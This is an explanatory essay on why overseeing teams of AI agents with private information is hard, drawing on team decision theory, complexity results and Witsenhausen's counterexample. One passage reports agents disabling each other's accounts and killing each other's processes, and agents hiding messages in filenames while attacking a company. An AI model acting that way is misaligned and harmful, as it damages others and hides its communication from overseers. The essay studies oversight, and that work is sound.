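# Why overseeing teams of AI agents with private observations is hard

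## Teams of AI agents, private observations and the three tasks of an overseer

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal in a loop. A language model plans a step, the software around it carries out the step with tools such as a file editor or a web browser, and the model uses the result to plan the next step. Companies and laboratories now put several such agents on one job, and each agent works from its own part of the information. The overseer is the person or system that sets the agents' rules, checks their work and answers for their failures, and it may have less information than any of them. In the 1950s, economists began to study groups whose members have different information, under the name of team decision theory, and computer scientists later worked out how much computation it takes to plan for such groups.

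Suppose customers of an online shop complain that their payments fail. Agent A reads the customer logs and writes a description of the fault. Agent B edits the shop's code to match the description. Agent C decides when to deploy the new code and installs it on the servers that customers use. The overseer, an engineer at the shop, wrote the instructions for all three agents and sees mainly the result, through a notice that the repair is live and, the next morning, the number of completed payments.

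The number has fallen. A had seen in the logs that only cards saved before March were failing, but thought the date was a minor detail and left it out. B found a new format for card records in the code, concluded that the checkout should use it, and switched the checkout to that format. Every test passed. C could see that the card database was being converted to the new format, oldest cards first, and that only a third of the conversion was complete, but had no information connecting this with B's change. As a result, the change fixed the old cards and broke the newer ones, which were the majority. Anyone who had known the date, the code and the state of the database would have waited for the conversion to finish or made the code accept both formats.

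| | Sees | Does not see | Decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | Customer logs | Code, servers, database | What the description contains |
| Agent B | A's description, code, test results | Logs, servers, database | What to change in the code |
| Agent C | Test results, servers, database | Logs, reasons for the change | When to deploy |
| Overseer | Notice of deployment, payments the next day | Most of what A, B and C see | The instructions for A, B and C |

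### Why the agents see different things

An agent sees what is in its context, which is the text available to the model at a given moment, including instructions, messages and tool output. Contexts are separate by default. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) point out that even copies of one agent design behave as distinct entities, each with its own context. They count it as a risk factor when the state of a task is spread across contexts and handoffs, with "no single record holding the whole picture".

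A context also holds a limited number of tokens, the words or fragments of words in which models read text. A month of logs from a busy shop can exceed that limit, so A has to condense them, which is how it lost the date. Agents can also lose track of text that does fit, since they tend to drift from their task or forget parts of it as an interaction grows long.

Access rights divide information among agents by design. Customer logs contain names and card details that an agent editing code does not need. Organisations have long given each employee only the permissions their role requires, and Reid and colleagues recommend the same for agents.

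Finally, the agents may have different owners. If C belongs to the company that hosts the shop's servers, the engineer cannot simply read C's context. Reid and colleagues distinguish deployments where one organisation governs every agent, where several organisations share an agreed set of rules, and where agents meet on the open internet with no common authority. Larger contexts would help A with its logs, but they would not change the access rights or the ownership of C.

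### The scale of present use

Three agents are a small team by the standards of the leading laboratories. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how a group of about 10,000 concurrent agents settled in September 2026 whether the equations of fluid motion can break down. Agents could communicate within their group, and the company used its coding agent, Codex, to pass the most useful insights between groups. The proof came 88 hours after the first agents started. Work on the problem took 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion tokens of output. At ten seconds per message, an overseer would need 7,500 hours to read them all, which is more than three and a half years of full-time work.

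Anthropic's teams of agents have also grown quickly. In September 2026 the company published a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which dozens of agents and one researcher had produced in 11 days. Two months later, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) described a second run in which 1,000 agents (one lead and 999 helpers) reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours without a researcher directing them. Each agent had its own virtual machine, because a single shared machine had reached its limits at about 100 agents. The agents used a common database to claim tasks, share notes and log finished work.

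Ordinary businesses had not gone nearly so far by the middle of the year. Reid and colleagues consulted insurers, banks, marketplaces and startups, and found that firms had many agents but seldom deliberately connected them into systems. The main exception was coding tools that hand sub-tasks to worker agents. Where customer-facing systems did chain agents together, often only one was active at a time and it received the full original context, which makes an accident like the shop's unlikely.

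### The vocabulary of teams

A team, in the technical sense, is a set of agents with one shared objective and different information. *Dynamic Team Theory of Stochastic Differential Decision Systems* (2013) traces the idea to Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner, who had management, organisations and government in mind. The shared objective distinguishes a team from a market or a contest, where the participants want different things, and the difference in information distinguishes it from a single planner who controls every action. *Common Information Approach for Static Team Problems with Polish Spaces* (2023) attributes the mathematical difficulty to this difference in information. When agents cannot share what they know, standard methods of decision theory no longer apply directly, including dynamic programming, which solves a long problem by working back from its last step. Language-model agents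 can send messages, but a message can omit relevant information, as A's omitted the date.

A private observation is anything one agent sees that the overseer or at least one other agent does not. The date was private to A, and the state of the database was private to C. Common information is what every agent knows and can rely on the others knowing. In the shop, it might be the original complaint and the standing instructions, if all three agents have received them and each can rely on the others having them. If B and C had each come across the date by accident, all three agents would have known it, but it would not have been common information, because A could not have relied on the others knowing it.

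The information structure fully specifies who knows what at each decision. *Information Structure Design in Team Decision Problems* (2017) treats it as something an engineer can change by adding a link that carries a measurement from one agent to another. When agents act in turn, the specification must also cover which actions affect what others see. For example, B's edit changes the test results, which are part of the information C uses.

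A joint policy is a set of rules, one per agent, each mapping what that agent has seen to what it does. A's rule turns logs into a description, B's turns a description and a body of code into an edit, and C's turns test results and server states into a decision to deploy or wait. Nobody writes these rules out in full for a language model, but the choice of model, the instructions and the permissions determine them indirectly. The distinction between policy and information structure still matters in practice. The engineer could have prevented the failure by telling C never to deploy during a database conversion, which changes the joint policy, or by sending C an account of what B's edit depends on, which changes the information structure.

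### Cooperative agents

Team theory assumes that agents are cooperative, meaning that each shares the team's goal and none hides or distorts what it knows for its own ends. The agents discussed below are cooperative unless explicitly stated otherwise.

Real agents do not always fit the description. For Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), researchers told three copies of a model to translate the same program, each into a different programming language, without telling any copy about the other two. The copies soon took one another for saboteurs, disabled each other's accounts and wrote scripts to kill each other's processes. Nearly all runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce, while most runs with two older models ended by force or were never settled. Agents can also cooperate closely with one another against their overseer's wishes. Anderson recounts in *Lessons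 from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* how OpenAI agents passed hidden messages to one another through filenames in a compromised software repository while they attacked the company Hugging Face.

However, the problem remains even when the agents mean well. In another of Anthropic's experiments, groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option, and each fact that would have corrected the choice was known to only one agent. A lone agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Groups running Mythos 5 were right in about 85% of 400 trials, and groups running the other models in only 17 to 36%. No agent had a reason to mislead the others, so the groups did worse because the facts were divided among the agents and because of how they discussed them.

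### Coordination, verification and attribution

An overseer has three tasks, which are easy to run together under the one word "oversight".

Coordination is the choice of good rules for the team. Most of it happens before a run, when the engineer decides what A must report and when C should hold back. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a study of how scientists supervise agents in a biology laboratory, Passi and Singh call this shaping of tasks, constraints and permissions before execution "steering". Coordination gets harder as agents depend more on each other's work. When Anthropic set 45 agents to look for security flaws in 15 software projects, one agent missing a flaw did not spoil another's work. Swarms that had to build a computer game together fared worse. As they grew from 10 agents to 80, a smaller fraction of the proposed code changes made it into the shared code, and for two older models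 the fraction fell steeply.

Verification means checking that the rules, or one particular run, are acceptable. Approving a rule takes much more than approving a run, because a rule covers every situation the agents might meet, including an old card that no test contains, while a run is a single history that an overseer with good records can review. Passi and Singh separate monitoring, which happens while the agents work, from auditing, which happens afterwards. They argue that either is useful only if a person has enough knowledge of the system, can see enough of its actions and has enough control over it to step in before a small divergence grows. The engineer at the shop can stop the deployment but has no way of telling that it needs to be stopped that night.

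Attribution means finding whoever caused a failure. Reid and colleagues consider this a straightforward matter of record keeping when there is only one agent. With several agents, someone may have to reconstruct the chain of actions afterwards, and some failures have no single origin. The shop's failure has at least three possible causes: A left out the date, B dropped support for the old format, and C deployed in the middle of a conversion. A different choice by B or C would have saved the payments, and a fuller description from A might have too.

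A theorem about one of these tasks need not apply to the others. In the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, coordination was an obstacle. Early attempts in the first version of the project failed because the agents lost track of the project's state. But verification was mechanical, because the agents wrote in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Anthropic therefore could not have inferred how hard the finished proof was to check from a result that good rules are hard to find.

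A rule can also be easy to choose even when it is hard to attribute a failure. For example, two agents might share one account on a server and have one instruction, to restart the server when it stalls. That rule is easy to choose, but if the server restarts during a customer's payment and the log records only the account, nobody can tell from the log which agent restarted it. A failure also doesn't prove that anyone chose badly, because even the best possible rule for C, given what C can see, will sometimes lead to a bad deployment. In that case, attribution may find the action that caused the loss but no fault in the policy. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research, also keeps the tasks apart. Its *Multi-Agent Oversight and Control* calls for tools that trace failures to particular agents, interactions or delegations, and lists methods of control as a separate need.

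### How computer scientists grade difficulty

Some of the strongest results about teams concern how much computation coordination requires. They use the terms of complexity theory, which describes how the work grows with the size of the problem. For a team, that size includes the number of agents, possible observations, possible actions and time steps. Growth is polynomial if a fixed power of the size, such as its square, bounds the work, and exponential if the size appears in the exponent. For a problem of size 100, the square is 10,000, while 2 to the power of 100 is about 10 to the power of 30. A machine that performs a billion steps per second would finish 10,000 steps in a hundred-thousandth of a second, but would need about 40 trillion years for 2 to the power of 100.

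Complexity classes group yes-or-no questions by the resources needed to answer them. P contains the questions that an algorithm can answer in polynomial time. NP contains those for which a proposed solution can be checked in polynomial time. An example is whether an overseer can divide a list of repair jobs among three agents so that no two conflicting jobs go to the same agent. A given division can be checked quickly, even if finding one takes much longer. PSPACE contains the questions that an algorithm can answer with a polynomial amount of memory. The algorithm may run for a very long time, because it can reuse that memory. NEXP contains the questions for which a proposed solution may be exponentially long and may take exponential time to check. Each class includes the ones before it.

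A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class can be translated into it in polynomial time. It is among the hardest problems in the class, because a fast algorithm for it would yield fast algorithms for all the others. Dividing the repair jobs is complete for NP. Planning a limited number of steps for one agent that sees only part of its situation is complete for PSPACE, and the corresponding problem for a team, modeled as a Dec-POMDP, is complete for NEXP. A problem complete for NP or PSPACE has no polynomial-time algorithm provided that class is larger than P. A theorem from the 1960s implies that NEXP is larger than P, however, so its complete problems have no polynomial-time algorithm.

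These statements describe the worst cases as problems grow, so a particular small team may still be easy to plan for. Suppose A, B and C each distinguish ten possible observations and choose once between two actions. Each then has 1,024 possible rules, and the team has about a billion joint policies, which a computer can try one by one. With twenty observations each, there are about a billion times as many.

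## Deciding separately for a shared goal

In *Elements for a Theory of Teams*, Marschak (1955) began the study of organisations with the team, which he called "a particularly simple form of organization". Radner and Marschak (1955) developed the mathematics in *Team Decision Problems*, a discussion paper that became a journal article in 1962, and published their book *Economic Theory of Teams* in 1972. Much of this work concerns teams that act only once.

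### A static team

In a static team problem, nobody knows the state of the world, θ (theta), but its probabilities are known. Each agent receives a signal that depends on the state and perhaps on noise, and follows a rule that maps its signal to an action. The state and all the actions determine a single cost for the team, and the aim is to find the rules with the lowest expected cost. Maximizing a payoff is the same problem with the sign reversed.

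"Static" means that no agent's action affects another agent's signal, as when two agents read separate data and act at the same moment. The online shop's team of three agents is not static, because B reads what A writes. Teams whose actions change what others see are harder to plan for.

Pynadath and Tambe (2002), in *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem*, extended the model to AI agents that act repeatedly. They assume that every agent knows the probabilities and the cost, and knows that the others do too. An overseer can relax this assumption by working out the rules and giving them to the agents, but then the overseer has to know the probabilities and the cost.

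### Improving one rule at a time

A single agent can find its best rule by taking each signal separately and choosing the action with the lowest expected cost given that signal. With 20 possible signals and two actions, this means evaluating 40 pairs of signal and action instead of about a million rules. *The common-information approach to multi-agent teams* (Mahajan, 2024) explains why this method does not carry over to teams. The best action for one agent depends on the other agents' rules, so the method works only while those rules stay fixed.

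An overseer can still use it in turns: fix every rule but one, improve that one, move on to the next agent, and stop when no single change helps. The joint policy that remains is person-by-person optimal. For two agents with rules g₁ and g₂ and expected cost J, this means that

J(g₁, g₂) ≤ J(h₁, g₂) and J(g₁, g₂) ≤ J(g₁, h₂)

for all alternative rules h₁ and h₂. A team-optimal policy meets a stronger condition, J(g₁, g₂) ≤ J(h₁, h₂), which also covers changes to both rules at once. Every team-optimal policy is person-by-person optimal, but the reverse can be false. An overseer who audits a team by asking of each agent in turn whether it could have had a better rule, given what the others do, is testing only the weaker condition.

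### Radner's theorem

Radner found conditions under which a person-by-person optimal policy is also team-optimal. The actions must be numbers that can vary continuously, and the cost must be a smooth and convex function of them. A cost function is convex if the cost at any point on the line between two combinations of actions is no higher than the corresponding weighted average of their costs. A bowl-shaped function is convex, while one with two separate valleys is not. The theorem also needs some regularity conditions, mainly that the relevant averages exist and are finite. If the cost is strictly convex (a bowl with no flat parts), there is only one team-optimal policy. *Convex Analysis in Decentralized Stochastic Control, Strategic Measures and Optimal Solutions* (Yüksel and Saldi, 2016) gives a general version of the theorem that includes later work by Krainak and colleagues.

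To compare a person-by-person optimal policy with any rival policy, we can move all the agents gradually from the first to the second at the same pace. Because the expected cost is smooth, its initial rate of change is the sum of the rates that each agent would cause by moving alone. None of those rates is negative, since otherwise an agent could lower the expected cost by changing only its own rule. The expected cost therefore does not fall at the start. Because it is also convex along the path, it cannot fall later either, so the rival policy cannot have a lower expected cost.

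### Two agents renting servers

Suppose two agents rent servers for the same shop, each in a different data centre. Let θ be the amount by which tomorrow's demand differs from normal, and let it follow the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Agent 1 sees y₁ = θ + w₁ and agent 2 sees y₂ = θ + w₂, where the two noise terms are independent and also standard normal. The agents change their capacity by u₁ and u₂, and the team pays

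(u₁ + u₂ − θ)² + u₁² + u₂².

The first term is the penalty for missing demand, and the others are the costs of changing capacity in each place.

Agent 1 wants the lowest expected cost given y₁. Setting the derivative with respect to u₁ to zero gives

2u₁ + E[u₂ | y₁] − E[θ | y₁] = 0,

where E[θ | y₁] is the average value of θ given y₁. Half the variance of the signal is noise, so this average is y₁/2. The average value of y₂ given y₁ is also y₁/2. If agent 2 uses the rule u₂ = k·y₂, agent 1's best reply is therefore u₁ = ((1 − k)/4)·y₁. The two rules are best replies to each other when k = (1 − k)/4, which gives k = 0.2.

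The rules u₁ = 0.2y₁ and u₂ = 0.2y₂ are therefore person-by-person optimal. Because the cost is smooth and strictly convex, Radner's theorem implies that they are the best of all possible pairs of rules, including nonlinear ones. Under these rules the team misses demand by −0.6θ + 0.2w₁ + 0.2w₂. The average square of this error is 0.36 + 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.44. Each of the two agents' own changes adds 0.04 × 2 = 0.08, so the expected cost is 0.60.

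Improving one agent's rule at a time quickly brings both factors close to 0.2. If agent 2 starts by doing nothing, agent 1's best factor is 0.25. Agent 2's best factor is then 0.1875, after which agent 1 changes to 0.203 and agent 2 to 0.199.

The factor is slightly higher than 1/6. If both agents knew θ, each would change its capacity by θ/3, so an agent that put its own estimate, y₁/2, in place of θ would use a factor of 1/6. If both did so, the expected cost would be 0.611. This factor is too low because an agent that sees a signal of 3 should expect the other to see only 1.5 and to change its capacity by half as much.

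Linear rules are optimal in every static team with a strictly convex quadratic cost and jointly Gaussian signals (signals whose weighted sums all follow bell curves, as here). Mahajan, Martins and colleagues (2012), in *Information Structures in Optimal Decentralized Control*, explain that this is because, if the other agents use linear rules, each agent faces a standard problem whose best answer is also linear. Afshari and Mahajan (2017), in *Static teams with common information*, state Radner's formula for the factors, which solve a system of linear equations. For the two data centres, the equations are 4k₁ + k₂ = 1 and k₁ + 4k₂ = 1. A thousand agents with one signal and one action each would need a thousand such equations, which an ordinary computer can solve in about a second. Mahajan and colleagues wrote in 2012 that very little was known about how to solve other kinds of static team.

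### The price of private information

If both agents saw both signals, their estimate of θ would be (y₁ + y₂)/3, and each would change its capacity by a third of that estimate. The remaining uncertainty about θ contributes 1/3 to the expected cost and the agents' response to the estimate contributes 2/9, for a total of 5/9, or about 0.556. Private information raises the expected cost by about 0.044, to 0.60, even though both agents use the best rules available to them.

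| What each agent sees | Best action for each agent | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No change | 1 |
| Its own signal | 0.2 × its signal | 0.600 |
| Both signals | (y₁ + y₂)/9 | 0.556 |
| θ itself | θ/3 | 0.333 |

In this example the team loses much more to noise than to the division of information, so the shop would gain more from better forecasts than from connecting the agents. Afshari and Mahajan use a similar subtraction to calculate how much a team would save by adding a channel that broadcasts an observation to every agent. The channel is worth building if it costs less than that. The saving can be large. In one of their examples, four agents arranged in a ring estimate the same quantity, and the team is penalised for their errors and for disagreement between neighbours. One extra observation that all four can see, as noisy as their private ones, lowers the expected penalty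 from 3 to about 1.71.

Deciding separately sometimes adds no loss. Mahajan and colleagues describe a team facing three possible states, in which one agent can recognise only the first state and the other only the third. The best separate rules still reach the lowest possible loss in every state.

Language-model agents can lose far more performance when information is split among them than they would under the best rules. In *TeamGym*, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) took decisions from law, finance, medicine and software engineering and identified the minimal set of facts each required. They gave all the facts to one model, or one fact to each member of a team whose coordinator could question the members in turn. On average across eight models, the teams' success rate was 22.9 percentage points lower than the single model's. A coordinator who had received every fact would have known as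 much as the single model, so most of this gap probably comes from how the agents communicated rather than from a limit that even the best rules would face.

### A team stuck on the worse option

Suppose two agents exchange files and each must use either an old format, option 0, or a new one, option 1. The team earns 10 if both use the new format, 6 if both use the old one, and nothing if they differ. The team currently uses the old format.

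An overseer who audits agent 1 finds that the payoff would fall from 6 to 0 if that agent alone switched formats. The same is true of agent 2. Both agents therefore pass the audit, and the team keeps earning 4 less than it could on every run. Neither agent has misunderstood the goal, and the problem would exist even if neither had any private information.

Radner's theorem does not apply because the choice is not convex. To see this, suppose each agent independently chooses the new format with probability t, which turns a yes-or-no choice into a continuous one. The expected payoff is then 10t² + 6(1 − t)². As t rises from 0 to 1, the payoff falls from 6 to 3.75 at t = 3/8, returns to 6 at t = 3/4, and reaches 10 at t = 1. A gradual change therefore lowers the expected payoff before raising it, even when both agents change together.

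With two agents, the overseer can simply compare all four combinations. But if ten agents had to agree on a format, the overseer could change the choices of up to nine at once and still find no improvement. When the agents also have private observations, the overseer has to compare whole joint policies instead of single combinations of actions.

The one-agent audit can fail even when the team's cost is convex, if the cost has sharp corners. Suppose two agents set the price of one product on two websites. The right price is 1, and the team's cost is 2|u₁ − u₂| + |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|. If both prices are 0, the cost is 2, and an agent that raises its price alone adds more in disagreement than it saves in error. Neither agent can improve the result alone, although raising both prices to 1 would cut the cost to zero. The audit can fail in this way even when, as here, the best rules are easy to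 compute. *The Application of Linear Programming to Team Decision Problems* uses an example to show how linear programming, a standard optimisation method, can find them when the payoff consists of flat pieces.

Many practical choices, such as which file format to use, are discrete. *A Class of Team Problems with Discrete Action Spaces* (De Waal and van Schuppen, 2000) was motivated by networked computers that each decide whether to run a job or pass it to another machine. Solving a continuous version of such a problem and rounding the answer is unreliable, because the best whole-number solution can be arbitrarily far from the continuous one. De Waal and van Schuppen instead replaced convexity with a comparable property for whole numbers. For a class of two-agent teams, they could then determine in which direction to search for a policy better than a given person-by-person optimal one. Whether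 to deploy code or wait is also a discrete choice, so an overseer who wants to rely on one-agent audits would first have to show that the costs have some similarly helpful structure.

### Finding the best rules is NP-hard

*On the Complexity of Decentralized Decision Making and Detection Problems* (Tsitsiklis and Athans, 1985) showed that no fast method can find the best rules for every discrete team unless P equals NP.

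They began with a version that has no probabilities or costs. A table lists which combinations of actions are acceptable for every combination of observations. The problem is to determine whether the agents can follow rules that always lead to an acceptable combination without communicating. A single planner who saw all the observations would only have to look up the right row. The problem is also manageable for two agents with two actions each, because fixing one choice quickly forces others and an algorithm can follow the consequences. But it becomes NP-complete if one of the two agents has a third action, or if there is a third agent.

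When the problem includes probabilities and costs, finding the rules with the lowest expected cost is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP, even for two agents with two actions each and costs of only 0 or 1. The size of the problem grows with the number of possible observations. Tsitsiklis and Athans attribute the difficulty to the lack of a simple way to tell whether a person-by-person optimal policy, which may be fairly easy to find, is also the best for the team. Radner's theorem guarantees that it is for convex problems.

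In their example of two sensors, the difficulty depends on how the observations are related. Each sensor sends one bit to a centre, which must decide between two hypotheses, such as whether an intruder is present. If the observations are independent given the true hypothesis, each sensor only needs to send a 1 when its evidence passes a threshold. With 20 possible observations per sensor, that leaves 21 candidate rules each and 441 pairs to compare. Without independence, an exhaustive search may have to cover 2⁴⁰ pairs, about a trillion. The general problem is NP-complete even if anyone who saw both observations would know the truth with certainty. Two AI monitors built on the same model or reading overlapping logs may well make related errors, and then the threshold method no longer applies.

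The problem can remain hard even when the agents know a good deal about each other's observations. The version without costs is still NP-complete when one agent can narrow the other's observation down to three possibilities and the other can narrow the first's down to two. It becomes tractable if the two agents' observations are readings on a common scale that never differ by more than a fixed amount, as with two thermometers in one room.

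These are worst-case results, and Tsitsiklis and Athans acknowledge that average performance may matter more in practice. They recommend looking for approximately optimal rules and letting agents exchange some messages that are not strictly necessary. These messages can save much of the computation needed to design rules for agents that don't communicate, even if they don't improve the decisions.

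## Witsenhausen's counterexample: actions that also carry information

Radner's theorem covers static teams, but in 1968 the control theorist Hans Witsenhausen published a problem in which one agent's action changes what the other sees. The problem is otherwise very simple, with two agents who each act once, bell-curve uncertainty and a quadratic cost. In a static team with these features, linear rules would be optimal, as they were for the two data centres. Witsenhausen showed that in some cases nonlinear rules beat every linear one, and nobody has yet found the best rules for those cases.

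### The problem

Suppose a machine's setting is off target by x₀, which follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Two agents correct it in turn.

1. Agent 1 sees x₀ exactly and changes the setting by u₁, at a cost of k²u₁². The setting is now off by x₁ = x₀ + u₁.
2. Agent 2 sees y = x₁ + v, where v is independent noise with mean 0 and variance 1. It subtracts u₂ at no cost, which leaves a final error of x₂ = x₁ − u₂.

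The team wants the rules u₁ = γ₁(x₀) and u₂ = γ₂(y) with the lowest expected cost

J = E[k²u₁² + x₂²].

Agent 1 sees the initial state x₀ exactly but incurs a penalty for every change it makes. The constant k sets the size of this penalty. Agent 2 can act without penalty but sees only a noisy version of the resulting state, x₁. The agents cannot send each other messages. If agent 2 also saw x₀, it could work out x₁ from agent 1's rule and cancel it exactly.

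Witsenhausen proved that a best pair of rules exists. He also proved that, whatever rule agent 1 follows, agent 2 should subtract the average value of x₁ given y, so only agent 1's rule remains to be chosen. Telsang, Djouadi and Charalambous (2025), in *General Decentralized Stochastic Optimal Control via Change of Measure*, point out that dynamic programming does not apply here, and that ordinary calculus is hard to use because changing agent 1's rule also changes the probabilities of what agent 2 sees.

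### Why linear rules looked safe

An engineer in 1968 had good reasons to expect linear rules to win. They are optimal for a single controller that remembers everything it has seen, if the system is linear, the noise Gaussian and the cost quadratic. In Witsenhausen's problem, moreover, linear rules are best replies to each other. If agent 1's rule is linear, x₁ and y are jointly Gaussian, and the average of x₁ given y is a multiple of y. If agent 2 subtracts βy, agent 1 faces a quadratic cost, and its best reply is

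x₁ = k²x₀ / (k² + (1 − β)²),

which is linear too.

Radner's theorem would complete the argument if the expected cost were convex, but it is not. Researchers usually study the case k = 0.2 and σ = 5. Let agent 1 leave a fraction a of the error in place, so that x₁ = a·x₀, and let agent 2 reply as well as it can. The expected cost is then

J(a) = (1 − a)² + 25a² / (1 + 25a²).

If agent 1 does nothing (a = 1), the cost is 0.962. If it removes the whole error (a = 0), the cost is 1. If it removes half (a = 0.5), the cost is 1.112, which is worse than either. Removing half adds a quarter of the cost of a full correction, but agent 2's remaining error hardly shrinks because it comes mostly from the noise in its reading.

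The cost curve therefore has two local minima, at a ≈ 0.958 and a ≈ 0.042, which in this case have the same cost of 0.96. At the first, agent 1 does almost nothing and agent 2 misses by about one unit. At the second, agent 1 does almost all the work, and its effort accounts for most of the cost. Both pairs of rules are person-by-person optimal, so an overseer who audits one agent at a time would approve either pair.

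### Signalling with two positions

In Witsenhausen's alternative, Agent 1 moves the setting to +5 if x₀ is positive and to −5 if it is negative. The average squared move is about 10.1, which adds 0.404 to the cost. Agent 2 then only has to tell +5 from −5. Its reading has the wrong sign only if the noise exceeds 5 in the opposite direction, which happens about three times in ten million, so the remaining error adds only 0.00002. The total cost of 0.404 is less than half that of the best linear rules.

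Agent 1's action changes the setting and also informs agent 2 about it. Conveying information through an action's effect on the world, without a message, is called signalling. Kron, Gattami and colleagues (2012), in *Iterative Source–Channel Coding Approach to Witsenhausen's Counterexample*, attribute the problem's difficulty to a "signaling-incentive": agent 1 has to weigh the cost of its move against the value of the information it gives agent 2. Agent 2 needs to know x₁, not x₀, and agent 1 makes x₁ easy to recognise by allowing it only two values.

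Bansal and Başar later reached a lower cost, 0.365, which corresponds to positions of about ±3.99, the average size of x₀, instead of ±5. Agent 1's moves are then shorter on average, and agent 2 still seldom confuses the two positions.

### More positions and sloping steps

With only two positions, agent 1 has to move an extreme setting a long way. Adding positions shortens the moves but puts the positions closer together, so agent 2 confuses them more often. If the positions are 6.5 units apart, for example, the average squared move is about 6.5²/12, or 3.5, which gives a penalty of 0.14. The noise exceeds half the spacing about once in 870 times. If agent 2 always picks the nearest position, each such mistake carries a penalty of about 42, which adds roughly 0.05 on average. Agent 2 can do better by choosing a value in between when its reading falls halfway between two positions.

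Lee, Lau and Ho found in 2001 that seven positions, at 0, ±6.5, ±13.2 and ±19.9, worked best in their search. Making the steps not quite flat lowered the cost a little further, to 0.1673. When Telsang and colleagues moved the positions slightly, to 0, ±6.15, ±12.8 and ±19.8, the cost rose only to 0.171.

Kron and colleagues reduced the cost to 0.16692. Their method improves the two rules in turn, which can easily end at a poor person-by-person optimal pair. To avoid this, they started with k = 3, where agent 1 should barely act, and lowered k in stages to 0.2, beginning each stage with the rules from the previous one. They assumed that agent 1's rule was symmetric around zero but imposed no other shape on it. Steps appeared once k fell to between 0.4 and 0.6. The final rule has four steps on each side of zero, although the cost is at most 0.00003 higher with three on each side, or seven in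 total. Later searches have improved only slightly on 0.16692, so the best known cost is still about 0.167.

| Agent 1's rule (k = 0.2, σ = 5) | Cost of moves | Cost of final error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, leaving 96% of the error | 0.002 | 0.958 | 0.960 |
| Linear, leaving 4% of the error | 0.918 | 0.042 | 0.960 |
| Two positions, ±5 | 0.404 | 0.00002 | 0.404 |
| Two positions, about ±3.99 | 0.363 | 0.002 | 0.365 |
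| Seven slightly sloping steps | 0.132 | 0.035 | 0.167 |
| Eight slightly sloping steps | 0.135 | 0.032 | 0.167 |

The slope follows from agent 1's own trade-off. Within one step, agent 2's estimate is nearly constant, at some value c. Agent 1 then wants the x₁ that minimises k²(x₁ − x₀)² + (x₁ − c)², and the answer is

x₁ = c + (x₀ − c)·k²/(1 + k²).

For k = 0.2 the slope is about 0.04. Agent 1 moves a setting that starts 3 units above c to about 0.12 above it, which saves the effort of moving it the rest of the way, and agent 2 can still recognise the step. In *Low-Power Optimal Strategy for Witsenhausen Counterexample*, Zhao, Le Treust and Oechtering (2025) interpret the sloping steps as a mixture of two pure strategies. When the penalty on effort is small, agent 1 should make x₁ a flat staircase that agent 2 can read easily. When the penalty is large, agent 1 should shift x₀ towards zero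 by one of a few fixed amounts, which gives pieces with a slope of one.

Most of the evidence for sloping steps comes from numerical searches, but some is theoretical. Ajorlou and Jadbabaie (2016), in *Local Optimality of Almost Piecewise-Linear Quantizers for Witsenhausen's Problem*, treat agent 1 as a leader who knows that a follower will see her action imperfectly. They prove that, when σ is at least 300 and k is close to 1/σ, some rules with almost straight, slightly sloping steps are local minima. No small change improves these rules, even if both agents change theirs at once. This is a stronger property than person-by-person optimality, though a very different pair of rules could still be better. They also show that some of these minima have a cost within a constant factor of the optimum.

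### How far linear rules can fall behind

In the standard case, the best linear rules have nearly six times the cost of the best known rules. Mitter and Sahai showed in 1999 that this ratio can be arbitrarily large. *The finite-dimensional Witsenhausen counterexample* (Grover, Park and Sahai, 2010) gives an example with k = 0.01 and σ = 500, so agent 1's effort has little weight in the cost but the setting can be hundreds of units off. The best linear rules have a cost of almost 1, because removing most of such large errors would add too much to the total, and agent 2 is left with its noisy reading. If agent 1 instead moves the setting to the nearest of a set of positions spaced 9.92 units apart, the cost is about 0.00089, roughly a thousandth as much.

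Agent 1 only moves the setting to the nearest position, less than five units away, so its cost hardly depends on σ. As k shrinks further, the positions can be spaced further apart. Agent 1's moves then cost less overall and agent 2 makes fewer mistakes, so the total cost approaches zero. If σ grows fast enough at the same time, the cost of the best linear rules stays near 1.

To measure how far evenly spaced positions are from optimal, Grover and colleagues also derived a lower bound on the cost of any pair of rules. In the example the bound is 0.000317, so the evenly spaced rule's cost is less than three times the optimum. They calculated that the ratio is at most 8 across all values of k and σ. They call these rules lattice strategies because the positions form a regular lattice, and they proved a similar guarantee for versions in which the setting consists of several numbers. The overseer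 of such a team could therefore use a rule that is easy to write down and know roughly how much worse it might be than the best rule, even though the best rule is unknown.

### The exact boundary for linear rules

Linear rules are sometimes optimal. Lu and Li (2026), in *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample*, proved exactly when. For each σ there is a critical value k_c(σ). If k is at or above it, one linear pair of rules is the unique optimum. If k is below it, every optimal rule for agent 1 is nonlinear. When σ is at most ½, k_c is zero, so linear rules are always optimal. For larger σ,

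k_c(σ) = (2 − q)·√(1 − q²),

where q is the only number between 0 and 1 that satisfies σ²q(2 − q)(1 + q)² = 1. For σ = 5 this gives q ≈ 0.019 and k_c ≈ 1.98, about ten times the standard value of k. As σ grows, k_c rises towards 2 and never passes it.

The proof for values below the boundary concerns extremely large errors. Suppose that, as errors grew, agent 1's rule approached leaving a fixed proportion of them. The team could instead pick a very high threshold and have agent 1 move every setting above it to one agreed position slightly beyond it. Almost all settings that extreme lie only just above the threshold, so the moves would be fairly short. Agent 2 would treat any reading close to the agreed position as exactly that position, and its error would nearly vanish. Noise would sometimes carry the reading of a less extreme setting into the same range, and agent 2 would misjudge it, but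 below the boundary this is so rare that the change still lowers the team's total penalty. So no rule that approaches a fixed proportion can be optimal. For values at or above the boundary, Lu and Li compared the linear rule with every possible distribution of x₁ and showed that the benefit of making x₁ more recognisable never outweighs the added penalty.

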